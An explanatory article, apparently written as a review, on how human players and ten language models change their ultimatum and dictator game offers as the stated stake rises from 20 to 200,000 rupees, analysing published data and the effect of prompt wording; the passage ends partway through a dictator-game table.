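# How language models' offers, concessions and demands change with the amount of money at stake in economic games

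## The games, the sums of money, and how people respond to larger ones

The ultimatum game and the dictator game are experiments in which players divide a sum of money. Economists and psychologists have run them with people since the 1980s to study bargaining, fairness and generosity. In the last few years, researchers have also run them with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model reads a description of the game that includes a sum of money, then replies with the amount it would give away. The experimenter can change the sum and ask again. Suppose a model offers the other player half of $10 but a twentieth of $10,000. Its offer rises from $5 to $500, even though the share it gives away is ten times smaller. A shrewd bargainer might do this, but so might a model that doesn't understand the game and is influenced by the larger number in the prompt. The two replies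 alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer the smallest amount allowed. Most people don't behave this way. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) note that people usually offer around 40% of the total and often refuse offers below 20%.

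In the dictator game, one player divides the sum and the other cannot reject the division, so gifts are not made to avoid rejection. Comparing this game with the ultimatum game gives a rough idea of how much of an ultimatum offer is generosity and how much is caution. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, cite an earlier review by Engel in which dictators gave away about 28% of the sum on average and 36% gave nothing.

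Since the sums vary so much, researchers usually work with the share offered, which is the amount offered divided by the total, so $4 out of $10 is a share of 0.40, or 40%. Some versions of the ultimatum game also ask the responder to name a minimum acceptable share before seeing any offer, and the deal goes through only if the offer meets that minimum. Both the offer and the minimum are binding demands, meaning that the player cannot revise them. In ordinary haggling, a greedy opening wastes a little time. Here, a proposer who tries to keep 90% and meets a responder with a minimum of 20% gets nothing, and loses out on more money when the sum is larger.

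No model receives any of the money. The sum is a stated stake, meaning a figure in the prompt, so these experiments cannot show how much a model would sacrifice for fairness, as a person's refusal of real money does. They can still test whether a model's choices are consistent. The prompt describes a player who will earn whatever the game yields, so a model that answers at $10 and again at $10,000 makes two choices on that player's behalf. If a single aim and steady beliefs about the other player would lead to both choices, the pattern is coherent tracking of the stakes. The other possible explanation is a salience effect, in which the model's choice changes because of how the number looks or what it is associated with, rather than how much money it represents. Distinguishing the two requires tests that vary the numeral and the stake independently.

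### What a consistent player would do

Let M be the stake, s the share offered, and p(s) the chance that the responder accepts that share. The proposer keeps M(1 − s) if the offer goes through and nothing if it fails, so the expected payoff is

M(1 − s)p(s).

M multiplies the whole expression, so it does not affect which share is best. If an offer of 30% beats an offer of 40% when M is $10, it beats it by the same ratio when M is $10,000. This property is called scale invariance: the player chooses the same share when every payoff is multiplied by the same positive factor. Where p is smooth, the best share satisfies p(s) = (1 − s)p′(s), which does not contain M. At that share, the expected gain from a slightly higher chance of acceptance equals the expected loss from giving away slightly more money.

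The table below illustrates this with invented acceptance chances. The third column gives the expected payoff as a fraction of the stake. The fourth is for a more cautious proposer, discussed later.

| Share offered | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff ÷ M | Cautious proposer's expected gain at M = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 30% | 80% | 0.56 | 1.66 |
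| 40% | 90% | 0.54 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.79 |

A proposer who wants the highest average payoff offers 30% here, whether the prize is lunch or a car.

One exception matters when interpreting average shares. If the proposer believes that the responder will accept anything above zero, the best offer is one unit of currency, which is a share of 1/M when the total is M units. In whole dollars, that is 10% of $10 and 0.01% of $10,000. The share falls steeply as the stakes rise only because money comes in units, while the proposer's aim and belief stay the same.

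The more interesting exceptions arise when acceptance depends on more than the share. A responder who refuses gives up sM to punish a stingy offer. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, point out that larger stakes need not change the decision if the satisfaction of punishing grows at least as fast as the value of the money forgone. If it grows more slowly, then at a large enough stake the responder will accept a share they would have rejected at a lower one.

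In an extreme case, a responder accepts any offer that is at least 20% of the total or at least $200. The lowest acceptable share is then 20% for totals up to $1,000, where 20% equals $200, and it shrinks as the total grows beyond that. The responder would accept $2 out of $10 (20%) and $200 out of $10,000 (2%). A proposer who knew this and still offered 20% of $10,000 would give away $1,800 more than necessary, so the coherent policy is to lower the share tenfold. If the responder instead accepts any offer of at least half the total or at least $500, the best offers are half of $10 and a twentieth of $10,000, which are the two replies at the start of this section.

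Risk aversion can push the other way. A person with modest savings may care much more about losing a $10,000 deal than about gaining a few hundred dollars more from it. Suppose a proposer has $1,000 in savings and values total wealth by its logarithm, a standard way of expressing that each further dollar matters less than the last. Given the acceptance chances in the table, this proposer still offers 30% of $10, because the gains are so small next to $1,000 that the logarithm is almost a straight line. At $10,000 the gains are large enough for the logarithm's curvature to matter, and the same proposer, with the same beliefs about the responder, offers 50%. The last column gives the expected rise in the logarithm of wealth, which is highest at an equal split.

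Caution makes the offered share rise with the stake only if the proposer has outside wealth, as in the example, or becomes more risk-averse as the sums grow. Suppose the proposer has no other money and values a payoff x as x raised to some fixed power between zero and one. The expected value of an offer is then M to that power, times a term that contains only s, so M again has no effect on the best share. The proposer makes a safer offer than a risk-neutral player would, but offers the same share at every stake.

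So a coherent proposer may lower the share, raise it or keep it the same as the stake grows. In the dictator game the recipient cannot refuse, so the dictator has no need to pay for acceptance or to offer extra as a precaution against refusal. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing at any stake. One who wants the two incomes in a fixed ratio gives a constant share. One who considers $50 a generous gift gives a smaller share as the total grows. Larney and colleagues expected human dictators to tend towards this last pattern, since giving away half costs $500 when the total is $1,000 and $5 when it is $10.

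This latitude makes it hard to prove from a few averages that a model's offers are incoherent, but some patterns are harder to justify than others. Suppose a model offered 40% of $20, 10% of $200 and 40% of $2,000. Those offers would make sense only if responders demanded a much smaller share at $200 than at the other two amounts, and there is little reason to expect that. A share that steadily rises or falls as the stakes grow is much easier to justify.

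### What people did when the sums grew

Experimenters worried early on that their results might depend on the small sums at stake. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996), in *On expectations and the monetary stakes in ultimatum games*, compared 50 pairs bargaining over $100 with 48 earlier pairs who had bargained over $10. They found no significant difference in offers or refusals, whether the proposer was chosen by chance or by a contest. When the choice was by chance, responders refused 3 of 24 offers at $10 and 5 of 27 at $100. The refusal rate was slightly higher at $100, but the numbers are too small for the difference to be meaningful.

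Researchers on an academic budget can afford to test a wider range of stakes where wages are low. Cameron did this in Indonesia for *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999), with sums of up to three times the average participant's monthly spending. As the stakes rose, responders became more willing to accept a given percentage. Proposers barely changed the percentage they offered, so on average they did not take advantage of this.

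Slonim and Roth ran their version in the Slovak Republic in 1994 with stakes of 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours of wages. Each person played ten rounds against different anonymous partners and kept the same role and stake throughout. Every pair divided 1,000 points in steps of 5, and only the exchange rate into crowns differed between sessions. This design is relevant to language models because any difference in play between stakes could not come from the size of the number being divided or from a coarser smallest unit at the low stake.

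Slonim and Roth excluded a few proposers with unusual habits, such as one who offered 5 of the 1,000 points every time. Among the rest, the mean first-round offers were 45.1% at a stake of 60 crowns, 46.0% at 300 and 42.3% at 1,500, and none of the differences was significant. Over all ten rounds, however, responders refused 25.6% of the offers below half at the lowest stake, 16.0% at the middle one and 13.6% at the highest. In the fitted model, which holds the offered share constant, the chance of refusing a 25% offer falls from 77.8% at the lowest stake to 33.4% at the highest. Even at the highest stake, three responders each turned down a 40% offer once, giving up 600 crowns, or roughly 25 hours' pay.

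Proposers seem to have learned from this. Among those who began with offers of at least 35%, average offers declined over the rounds at the two higher stakes and stayed level at the lowest. A language model that answers a single prompt gets no such feedback, so it is most like the first-round players in this experiment, who did not respond detectably to the stake.

Slonim and Roth simulated 500 data sets in which responders refused less often at high stakes, by the amount their own model estimated, and checked how often a first-round comparison would detect the difference. At the usual 5% significance level, it did so less than one time in twenty. With all ten rounds, comparing the lowest and highest stakes detected it every time. The difference is hard to detect because more than three quarters of all offers were at least 40% of the sum, and people seldom refuse such offers at any stake.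 The earlier reports of "no effect" on refusals used samples about the size of the first-round sample, so they are weak evidence that responders ignore the stakes.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues addressed both problems in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011). They recruited 916 people in villages in Northeast India and used sums of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, or about $0.41 to $410. To obtain enough low offers, they wrote instructions explaining that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount, and that a proposer facing such a responder should offer the minimum. The table below shows the mean offers; the last column multiplies the share by the stake.

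| Stake (rupees) | Hours of local wages, roughly | Mean share offered | Mean offer (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | .242 | 5 |
| 200 | 16 | .174 | 35 |
| 2,000 | 160 | .144 | 288 |
| 20,000 | 1,600 | .121 | 2,420 |

The share offered fell by half while the stake grew a thousandfold, so the average offer in rupees rose about five hundredfold. These proposers did not behave like a hypothetical proposer who offers only a fixed sum that any responder would accept. Andersen and colleagues also found that responders were less likely to refuse proportionally equal offers when the stakes were high. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the experiment, reports that responders refused more than a quarter of the proposals at 2,000 rupees, about a month's income, but only one of 24 at 20,000 rupees, about a year's. Offering smaller shares was sensible, since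 proposers at the highest stake lost very little to refusals.

The main weakness of the figure for 20,000 rupees is that it comes from only those 24 games, so a few generous or greedy proposers could shift the average noticeably. Another problem is that the instructions advised proposers to offer the minimum. This is probably why villagers dividing 20 rupees offered 24%, far below the 40% or so that is usual elsewhere. The wording was the same at every stake, so it cannot by itself explain why offers changed with the stake, but people who have just read that low offers are rational may respond differently to a larger prize than people who haven't. The same problem affects any comparison with these villagers, including the one Polachek and colleagues made when they gave nearly the same text to ten language models. Andersen and colleagues also let some participants earn money in an earlier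 task, 493 rupees on average, and found no significant effect of that wealth on offers. This is little evidence that savings of that size affect how people bargain, though the calculation above for a cautious proposer did include wealth.

Larney and colleagues pooled the experiments that paid real money and varied the amount, which gave them 31 comparisons from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants. They expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between the average offers at low and high stakes divided by the standard deviation of offers. A positive value means people offered a larger share when less was at stake.

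| Game | Comparisons | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 13 | 0.017 | −0.101 to 0.135 |
| Dictator | 18 | 0.145 | 0.022 to 0.269 |

The average effect of larger stakes on ultimatum offers is close to zero. The Indian experiment contributes 4% of the weight to that average, with an effect of d = 0.27 and an interval from −0.09 to 0.62. Dictators do give less when the sum is larger, but only by about a seventh of a standard deviation. Larney and colleagues had predicted a difference between the games because greed lowers offers in both, while in the ultimatum game the fear that the responder will refuse, and a large prize will be lost, keeps them up. The gap they found, 0.123, is in the predicted direction, but its 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 0.3, so it doesn't establish that the games differ.

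Most of the pooled experiments changed the stakes modestly. The median ratio of high to low was 10 in the ultimatum game and 4.5 in the dictator game, where the median "high" stake was $20. Such comparisons would miss an effect that appears only at large multiples, so Larney and colleagues checked whether larger ratios went with larger effects. In the ultimatum game they did not (the correlation was .07, and the slope turns negative without the Indian data). In the dictator game the correlation was .41, significant only on a one-tailed test. The regression line for the dictator game implies a medium-sized effect, d = 0.44, for a hundredfold increase, but only two of the 18 comparisons reached a hundredfold. Both came from one experiment in Bangladesh with 45 people in each comparison, and their results differ: d was 1.10 when the instructions framed the choice as giving and −0.10 when they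 framed it as taking. Some experiments on language models have multiplied the stakes by a thousand, and applying the dictator-game line to an increase that large is extrapolation.

The meta-analysis covers only offers, not what responders will accept. It also excludes hypothetical stakes, because people may not take them seriously and may not distinguish one imaginary sum from another. Language models only ever play for hypothetical stakes. The closest human parallel is a 1995 experiment by Straub and Murnighan, which Slonim and Roth describe in a footnote. For sums from $10 to $100, where people had a chance of being paid, the lowest offer they said they would accept averaged about 20% of the total. For hypothetical sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that average fell below 20%, and offers fell too. These sums were both larger and hypothetical, so either difference could explain the drop.

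## Ten models making ultimatum offers from 20 to 200,000 rupees

Polachek and colleagues gave ten language models the instructions that Andersen and colleagues had given to villagers in Northeast India, with each model acting as proposer. They kept the four original stakes, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a fifth of 200,000. They did this partly because of inflation, since 20,000 rupees is now worth only about $239, and partly to see how models would treat a much larger sum.

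Each prompt also stated how much money the proposer already had, either nothing or 493 rupees, which was the villagers' average earnings from their earlier task. Five stakes and two wealth levels make ten prompts. Polachek and colleagues sent each prompt to each model 150 times, which gives 1,500 offers per model, 300 at each stake. They left each model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, at the default, so the same prompt could produce different offers. They then repeated the procedure with one extra sentence in the prompt, and again with a dictator-game version.

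No human or machine accepted or refused the offers, so the experiment measures what the models propose but not what their proposals would have earned.

### The prompt

The prompt begins, "Respond to the following prompt as if you are human." The sentence about wealth comes next, followed by the instructions given to the villagers, almost word for word. These include a promise of payment in cash, the rules and the advice to offer the minimum. The final line is an instruction to reply with only a number, the amount to give the responder.

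A model therefore receives both a request to answer like a person and an argument for offering one rupee, which support very different offers. Polachek and colleagues print two samples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before it replies. Both are for a stake of 20 rupees and stated wealth of 493. In the first, the model writes that people often reject offers below 20%, considers 4 rupees and settles on 5. In the second, it alternates between 1, 5, 8 and 10, because the instructions support offering 1 and the request for a human answer supports offering more. It also considers whether the experiment tests obedience to the advice and whether the user wants the textbook solution, then settles on 5 without much conviction.

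Neither sample ends with a typical offer, since DeepSeek-R1's most common offer was one rupee and its average at this stake was only 1.26. But the samples suggest that small differences could change a reply from offering the minimum to offering what people offer, and that the resulting jump would have little to do with the amount at stake.

The stake appears five times in the prompt, and raising it from 20 to 200 rupees adds a zero each time but leaves the rest of the text the same. Because the amount of money and how the number is written always change together, this experiment can't separate their effects directly. It can only show whether a consistent proposer might produce the pattern of offers.

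### Which models took part

Between February 2025 and January 2026, Polachek and colleagues collected replies from ten models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1; Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro; Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5; DeepSeek-R1; and Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5.

Two of these names are doubtful because they don't match the identifiers that the researchers' program used to call the models, which are listed in the appendix. For Opus 4.1, the appendix gives claude-opus-4-5-20251101, but Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that identifier under Opus 4.5 and gives claude-opus-4-1-20250805 for Opus 4.1. For GPT-5.1, the appendix gives gpt-5-2025-08-07, which OpenAI's *GPT-5* lists as a version of GPT-5. The only dated version in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* is gpt-5.1-2025-11-13. Either the two identifiers in the appendix or the two names in the main text are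 wrong.

It matters which OpenAI model was used because GPT-5.1 does no reasoning before it answers unless the user asks for it, whereas GPT-5 reasons at a medium level by default, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*. Polachek and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as the only one of the ten models that reasons before replying. If they called GPT-5 with its default settings, that description is wrong, and the model that made the most even-handed offers also reasoned before replying. The names below follow the paper's main text.

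### What the models offered

The table gives the mean share offered at each stake, averaged over the two wealth levels, for the prompt without the extra sentence.

| Proposer | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers (Andersen and colleagues) | .242 | .174 | .144 | .121 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | .497 | .443 | .426 | .418 | .482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .448 | .346 | .366 | .369 | .340 |
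| Sonnet 4.5 | .385 | .400 | .400 | .300 | .350 |
| GPT-4o | .354 | .355 | .373 | .281 | .374 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .085 | .389 | .387 | .281 | .101 |
| GPT-4 | .167 | .182 | .321 | .253 | .201 |
| Opus 4.1 | .228 | .370 | .078 | .135 | .129 |
| Kimi K1.5 | .050 | .005 | .190 | .005 | .003 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .063 | .028 | .043 | .029 | .022 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | .059 | .013 | .003 | .001 | 0 |

Four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o) offered a larger share than the villagers at all four stakes that both groups faced. Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 offered a smaller share at all four, and the other four models offered a larger share at some stakes and a smaller one at others. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell with every increase in the stake. Polachek and colleagues describe the other nine models' shares as either roughly stable or non-monotonic, meaning that they both rose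 and fell.

That description covers very different behaviour. GPT-5.1 came close to scale invariance, with average shares that all lie within eight percentage points of each other. Multiplying these shares by the stakes gives mean offers of about 10, 89, 850, 8,400 and 96,000 rupees. An offer near half is almost sure to be accepted whatever the sum, and a proposer who wanted either to be fair or to avoid rejection could make all five. The dip in shares at the middle stakes is statistically clear, but a proposer who followed this pattern would give up very little.

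Opus 4.1's averages, worked out the same way, are about 5, 74, 156, 2,700 and 26,000 rupees. The fall from 37% of 200 to 8% of 2,000 looks erratic, but a proposer might justify it by thinking that a responder will take any offer above 150 rupees or so, because that is too much to throw away out of spite. The same proposer should also offer about 150 rupees out of 20,000, but Opus offered eighteen times as much. The pattern would make sense if responders became harder to please again at 20,000, but nothing in the prompt or in the human results supports this.

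GPT-3.5 Turbo offered less than 2 rupees out of 20 on average, then about 39% of both 200 and 2,000 rupees, and about 10% of 200,000. The later fall may have the same explanation as Opus's, that large sums are costly to refuse. The initial rise is harder to explain, because refusing a share of 20 rupees costs the responder almost nothing, so a proposer has most reason to fear a refusal at this stake. Greater caution about larger sums can't explain the rise either. Caution raises an offer above the one that maximises average earnings, and that offer would have to be about 8% of 20 rupees and far less than 39% of 200. A proposer would need to become extremely cautious over 200 rupees and then largely stop being cautious over 200,000.

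The GPT-3.5 figures are also weakened by missing data. Polachek and colleagues left out replies that strayed too far from the requested format, which removed 280 of the model's 1,500 offers, including 112 of the 300 at 2,000 rupees. No other model lost more than nine replies. The missing offers could have differed from the rest. If each had been between nothing and half of the stake, the true average would be at most 10% at 20 rupees, between 24% and 43% at 2,000, and between 8% and 20% at 200,000. Under that assumption, the average offer would still rise and then fall as the stake grew.

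GPT-4's offers also rise and then fall as the stake grows, but less sharply, peaking at 32% when the stake is 2,000 rupees. Gemini 2.5 Pro offers its largest share at the lowest stake and between 34% and 37% at all higher stakes.

Almost every average comes from 300 replies, so nearly any difference between averages is statistically significant. The difference between Opus's offers at 200 and 2,000 rupees has a t-statistic of 45, which means that another 300 replies to each prompt would give much the same averages. Rewording the prompts might still change the averages, and more replies to the same wording can't show by how much. Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all 300 times at each of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees (80, 800 and 6,000 rupees respectively), so the replies after the first few added no new information.

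Polachek and colleagues compare each model's average offer over the four shared stakes with a human average of .19, and on this basis they count Opus, at .20, as the same as the villagers. But 201 of the villagers' 458 offers were at the lowest stake and only 24 at the highest, so the human average is weighted towards the small sums, where the villagers were most generous. Counting the four stakes equally lowers it to .17. More importantly, Opus offered about twice the villagers' share at 200 rupees and about half of it at 2,000, and the two averages agree only because these differences cancel.

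### Offers of one rupee

Gemini 1.5 Pro looks like the model most responsive to the stakes. Polachek and colleagues suggest that the steady decline in the share it offers shows that it can take the value of the stakes into account, but the amounts in rupees make this less convincing. The table below gives these amounts for the three models with the lowest offers, calculated by multiplying their mean shares by the stakes. The published shares have only three decimal places, so the amounts for the larger stakes are rough. Gemini's 20 rupees at the fourth stake, for instance, could be from 10 to 30.

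| Stake (rupees) | Share if the offer is 1 rupee | Gemini 1.5 Pro, mean offer in rupees | Kimi K1.5, mean offer in rupees | DeepSeek-R1, mean offer in rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | .05 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 200 | .005 | 2.6 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | .0005 | 6 | 380 | 86 |
| 20,000 | .00005 | 20 | 100 | 580 |
| 200,000 | .000005 | under 100 | 600 | 4,400 |

A player who always offers one rupee gives away 5% of a 20-rupee stake and 0.5% of a 200-rupee stake, a drop of 4.5 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share dropped by 4.6 points between the same two stakes, so a constant one-rupee offer would account for almost all of this first and largest fall. The rest of the decline occurred when its offers were already below 1.5% of the stake.

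Gemini 1.5 Pro's average offer slightly more than doubled with each of the first two tenfold increases in the stake, and roughly tripled with the next. But offering 20 rupees out of 20,000 still effectively follows the prompt's advice to offer as little as possible. This policy is coherent if the responder accepts anything above zero, and it requires no information about what the money is worth, such as that 20,000 rupees is a year's income and 20 rupees is a trivial amount.

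The same arithmetic affects DeepSeek-R1, but less strongly. The model offers its largest average share, 6.3%, at 20 rupees, where one rupee, the smallest offer above zero, accounts for 5 percentage points. Subtracting one rupee from the average offer at each stake leaves 1.3%, 2.3%, 4.3%, 2.9% and 2.2%. The lowest stake now has the smallest share, so there is no decline left to explain. Polachek and colleagues also describe this model's share as flat when they exclude the 20-rupee stake.

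Kimi K1.5's offers averaged exactly one rupee at both 20 and 200 rupees, with no variation, so it answered "1" every time. At 2,000 rupees its average rises to 380. The published average share of .190 and standard error of .014 are what would result if 38% of the replies had offered half and the rest one rupee, so 19% should not be taken as the model's typical offer. Similarly, three offers of half among 300 replies would account for the average at 20,000 rupees, and two would account for the average at 200,000.

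Kimi K1.5 seems to have had two answers, the minimum and an even split, and 2,000 rupees seems to be the only stake at which it often offered the even split. As a result, its average offer was about 380 rupees out of 2,000 but about 100 out of 20,000. Few of the other models' patterns are as hard to justify, since the larger total led to a smaller offer in rupees as well as a smaller share. A proposer willing to risk refusal at 200 and 20,000 rupees would need some reason to fear it more at 2,000.

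### Why a single slope hides the pattern

Polachek and colleagues also summarised each model with a regression. It explains the share offered, P, by the natural logarithm of the stake, by whether the prompt stated wealth of 493 rupees (W = 1) or none (W = 0), and by whether the prompt contained the extra sentence (HE = 1) or not (HE = 0):

P = α₀ + α₁ ln(Stake) + α₂W + α₃HE + ε.

They used a Tobit regression, a method for outcomes that pile up at a limit, because a share can't fall below zero. The coefficient α₁ is the change in the share for each unit of ln(stake), and a tenfold increase in the stake is 2.3 units. The villagers' coefficient of −0.020 means that the share falls by 4.6 percentage points with every tenfold increase.

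The table gives the coefficients from the pooled data. Its third and fourth columns are from separate regressions without and with the extra sentence.

| Proposer | ln(stake), both prompts | ln(stake), no extra sentence | ln(stake), extra sentence | Stated wealth | Extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | −0.020 | – | – | +0.011 | – |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.010 | −0.019 | −0.002 | −0.037 | +0.207 |
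| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.010 | −0.006 | −0.013 | +0.010 | +0.034 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.009 | −0.021 | +0.005 |
| Kimi K1.5 | −0.007 | −0.004 | −0.010 | −0.148 | +0.303 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.004 | −0.007 | 0 (always 30%) | −0.013 | −0.067 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.043 | +0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.001 | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.014 | +0.077 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.091 | −0.025 |
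| GPT-4o | +0.001 | −0.002 | +0.004 | −0.091 | +0.051 |
| GPT-4 | +0.003 | +0.006 | 0.000 | −0.149 | +0.150 |

By this measure, most models show the same pattern as people, but more weakly, with pooled coefficients from −0.010 to +0.003. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a coefficient of zero, the value for a player that offers the same share at every stake, although its average offer ranged from 8.5% to 39%.

A short calculation shows how this happens. Let s₁ to s₅ be the mean shares at the five stakes, from lowest to highest. Each stake is ten times the one before, so the stakes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With equal numbers of replies, the slope of the best-fitting straight line, per tenfold increase, is

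[2(s₅ − s₁) + (s₄ − s₂)] / 10.

Dividing this by 2.3 gives a coefficient on ln(stake). When the prompt lacks the extra sentence, the result is within 0.001 of the published coefficient for all ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has many missing replies.

The middle stake, s₃, is absent from the formula, so Kimi K1.5's offer at 2,000 rupees, the most striking feature of its behaviour, has no effect on its slope. GPT-3.5 Turbo's offers are low at both ends and fairly high at the two stakes next to the middle, which makes the differences in the formula small. Its slope is therefore near zero even though its offers rise and then fall, a pattern a straight line can't represent.

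Without the extra sentence, Opus 4.1 has nearly the same coefficient as the villagers (−0.019 compared with −0.020), but it does not replicate their pattern. The villagers' shares fell with each increase in the stake, while Opus's rose, fell steeply and then partly recovered.

By the same formula, a player who offered one rupee at every stake would have a coefficient of about −0.005. Without the extra sentence, the stingy models have similar coefficients, with Gemini 1.5 Pro at −0.006 and Kimi K1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 both at −0.004. Always offering the smallest unit of currency would therefore be enough to produce negative slopes about as steep as theirs.

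The coefficients also depend on which stakes the experiment includes. The villagers' coefficient covers four stakes and the models' covers five. If we drop the 200,000-rupee offers and count the remaining stakes equally, GPT-3.5 Turbo's coefficient rises from roughly zero to about +0.025, GPT-5.1's falls from −0.002 to −0.011, and GPT-4o's becomes −0.009. GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 all made their lowest offers at 20,000 rupees and raised them again at 200,000. If the stakes had stopped at 20,000 rupees, as they did in the Indian experiment, GPT-5.1's offers would have fallen at every step. No human has played the game for 200,000 rupees under these instructions, so we don't know whether people would also raise their offers at that stake.

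### The effect of stated wealth

Unlike the villagers, nine of the ten models offered less when the proposer had 493 rupees beforehand. Offers fell by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, 9 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and between 1 and 4 points for the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 1 point more.

A coherent proposer might well behave as most of the models did. Someone with no money has more reason to avoid leaving empty-handed, and a generous offer makes that less likely. The cautious proposer from the earlier calculation, who values total wealth by its logarithm, shows the same pattern. With the same invented acceptance chances and only a rupee or so of savings, this proposer offers half at every stake. With 493 rupees, the best offers are 30% of 20 or 200 rupees, 40% of 2,000, and half of 20,000 or 200,000. The savings matter less as the stake grows because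 493 rupees is about 25 times the lowest stake but only a quarter of one per cent of the highest.

Polachek and colleagues report one wealth coefficient for all five stakes together, so we can't tell from it whether a model's wealth effect has this form. For two models, though, the published figures are almost enough to tell.

Without the extra sentence, Kimi K1.5's wealth coefficient is −0.079, so the differences between its offers with no wealth and with 493 rupees must add up to about 0.395 across the five stakes. There was no difference at 20 or 200 rupees, because every reply was "1", and the average offers at 20,000 and 200,000 are too small to contribute much. Nearly all of the total must therefore come from the 2,000-rupee stake. Offers there averaged .190 overall, so they must have averaged about .38 with no wealth and close to zero with 493 rupees. The jump in Kimi's offers at 2,000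 rupees therefore came from only one of its ten prompts, the one with zero wealth at that stake. Having 493 rupees in savings made no difference at the 20-rupee stake, where it should matter most to a cautious proposer.

At a stake of 200,000 rupees, Sonnet 4.5's average offer has exactly the standard error that 150 offers of 30% and 150 offers of 40% would give. The wealth coefficient fits if the model offered 40% whenever the prompt stated no wealth and 30% whenever it stated 493 rupees. If so, savings of 493 rupees lowered the offer by 20,000 rupees. At a stake of 2,000 rupees, the same savings equal a quarter of the stake but had no effect. The savings' value as insurance against refusal can't explain this pattern. A reaction to the sentence about wealth, or to the number in it, seems more likely.

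The evidence for the other models is weaker. GPT-4's large wealth effect could be concentrated at the small stakes, as caution would imply, and the published averages don't rule this out. The researchers have put their data online, so splitting the offers by both stake and wealth would show whether the effect is concentrated there.

### The effect of one added sentence

In the second version of the prompt, Polachek and colleagues inserted "Respond as if you are human" just before the request for a bare number. They expected this to raise offers by reminding the models how people behave in the game. The basic prompt already opens with the same instruction, so the added sentence only repeats it closer to the point where the model must answer.

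The repetition changed several models' offers more than a ten-thousandfold change in the stake did. Kimi K1.5's average offer rose by 30 percentage points, from about 5% to 35% of the stake. Opus 4.1's rose by 21 points, GPT-4's by 15, DeepSeek-R1's by 8 and GPT-4o's by 5. Offers from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, while Sonnet 4.5's fell by 7 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 2.5.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the models were responding to wording and not to knowledge of human behaviour, because many of them already offered more than the villagers and then moved further away. This is fair if the villagers are the right standard, and they are the only people who have played for these sums after reading this advice. But Kimi K1.5, Opus 4.1 and GPT-4 moved closer to the roughly 40% that people offer in most ultimatum games. The sentence may have changed how the models weighed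 the prompt's request for human answers against its advice to make offers unlike those people usually make.

It also changed how offers varied with the stake. Opus 4.1's coefficient shrank from −0.019 to −0.002, and its fitted offers stayed near 40% whether the stake was 20 rupees or 200,000. The drop from 37% to 8% under the basic prompt therefore can't reflect a stable estimate of what responders will accept at 2,000 rupees. The declines for Kimi K1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro became about twice as steep. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a slight decline became a slight rise.

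Without the added sentence, Sonnet 4.5 offered between 30% and 40%, depending on the stake and apparently on the stated wealth. With it, the model offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 replies, from 6 rupees out of 20 to 60,000 out of 200,000.

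## The same ten models giving money away in the dictator game

Polachek and colleagues also gave their ten models a dictator version of the rupee prompt, with the same five stakes, two levels of stated wealth and 300 replies per stake. In the ultimatum game, a proposer may offer a smaller share of a larger sum because they expect the responder to accept less. In the dictator game the recipient cannot refuse, so if the share given changes with the stake, either the dictator wants to divide large sums differently or something else in the prompt has affected the answer.

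### How the prompt changed

The new prompt still calls the model a proposer, but the other player is now called a receiver. The rules about accepting or refusing an offer are gone, and the model's proposal is final. One sentence still mentions "the responder", apparently by mistake.

In the dictator prompt, the advice to offer the minimum is two sentences long instead of five. It leaves out the argument that a tiny offer should succeed and keeps only the point that giving the least leaves the proposer with the most. The minimum is now zero, while the ultimatum prompt pointed towards an offer just above zero. The dictator prompt also adds an explicit statement that the receiver's earnings depend on the model's decision.

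The two prompts therefore differ in more than the power to refuse, which complicates any comparison between them.

### What the models gave

The table shows the mean share given at each stake in rupees, averaged over the two wealth levels.

| Dictator | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .490 | .483 | .497 | .476 | .493 |
| GPT-4o | .482 | .461 | .427 | .468 | .473 |
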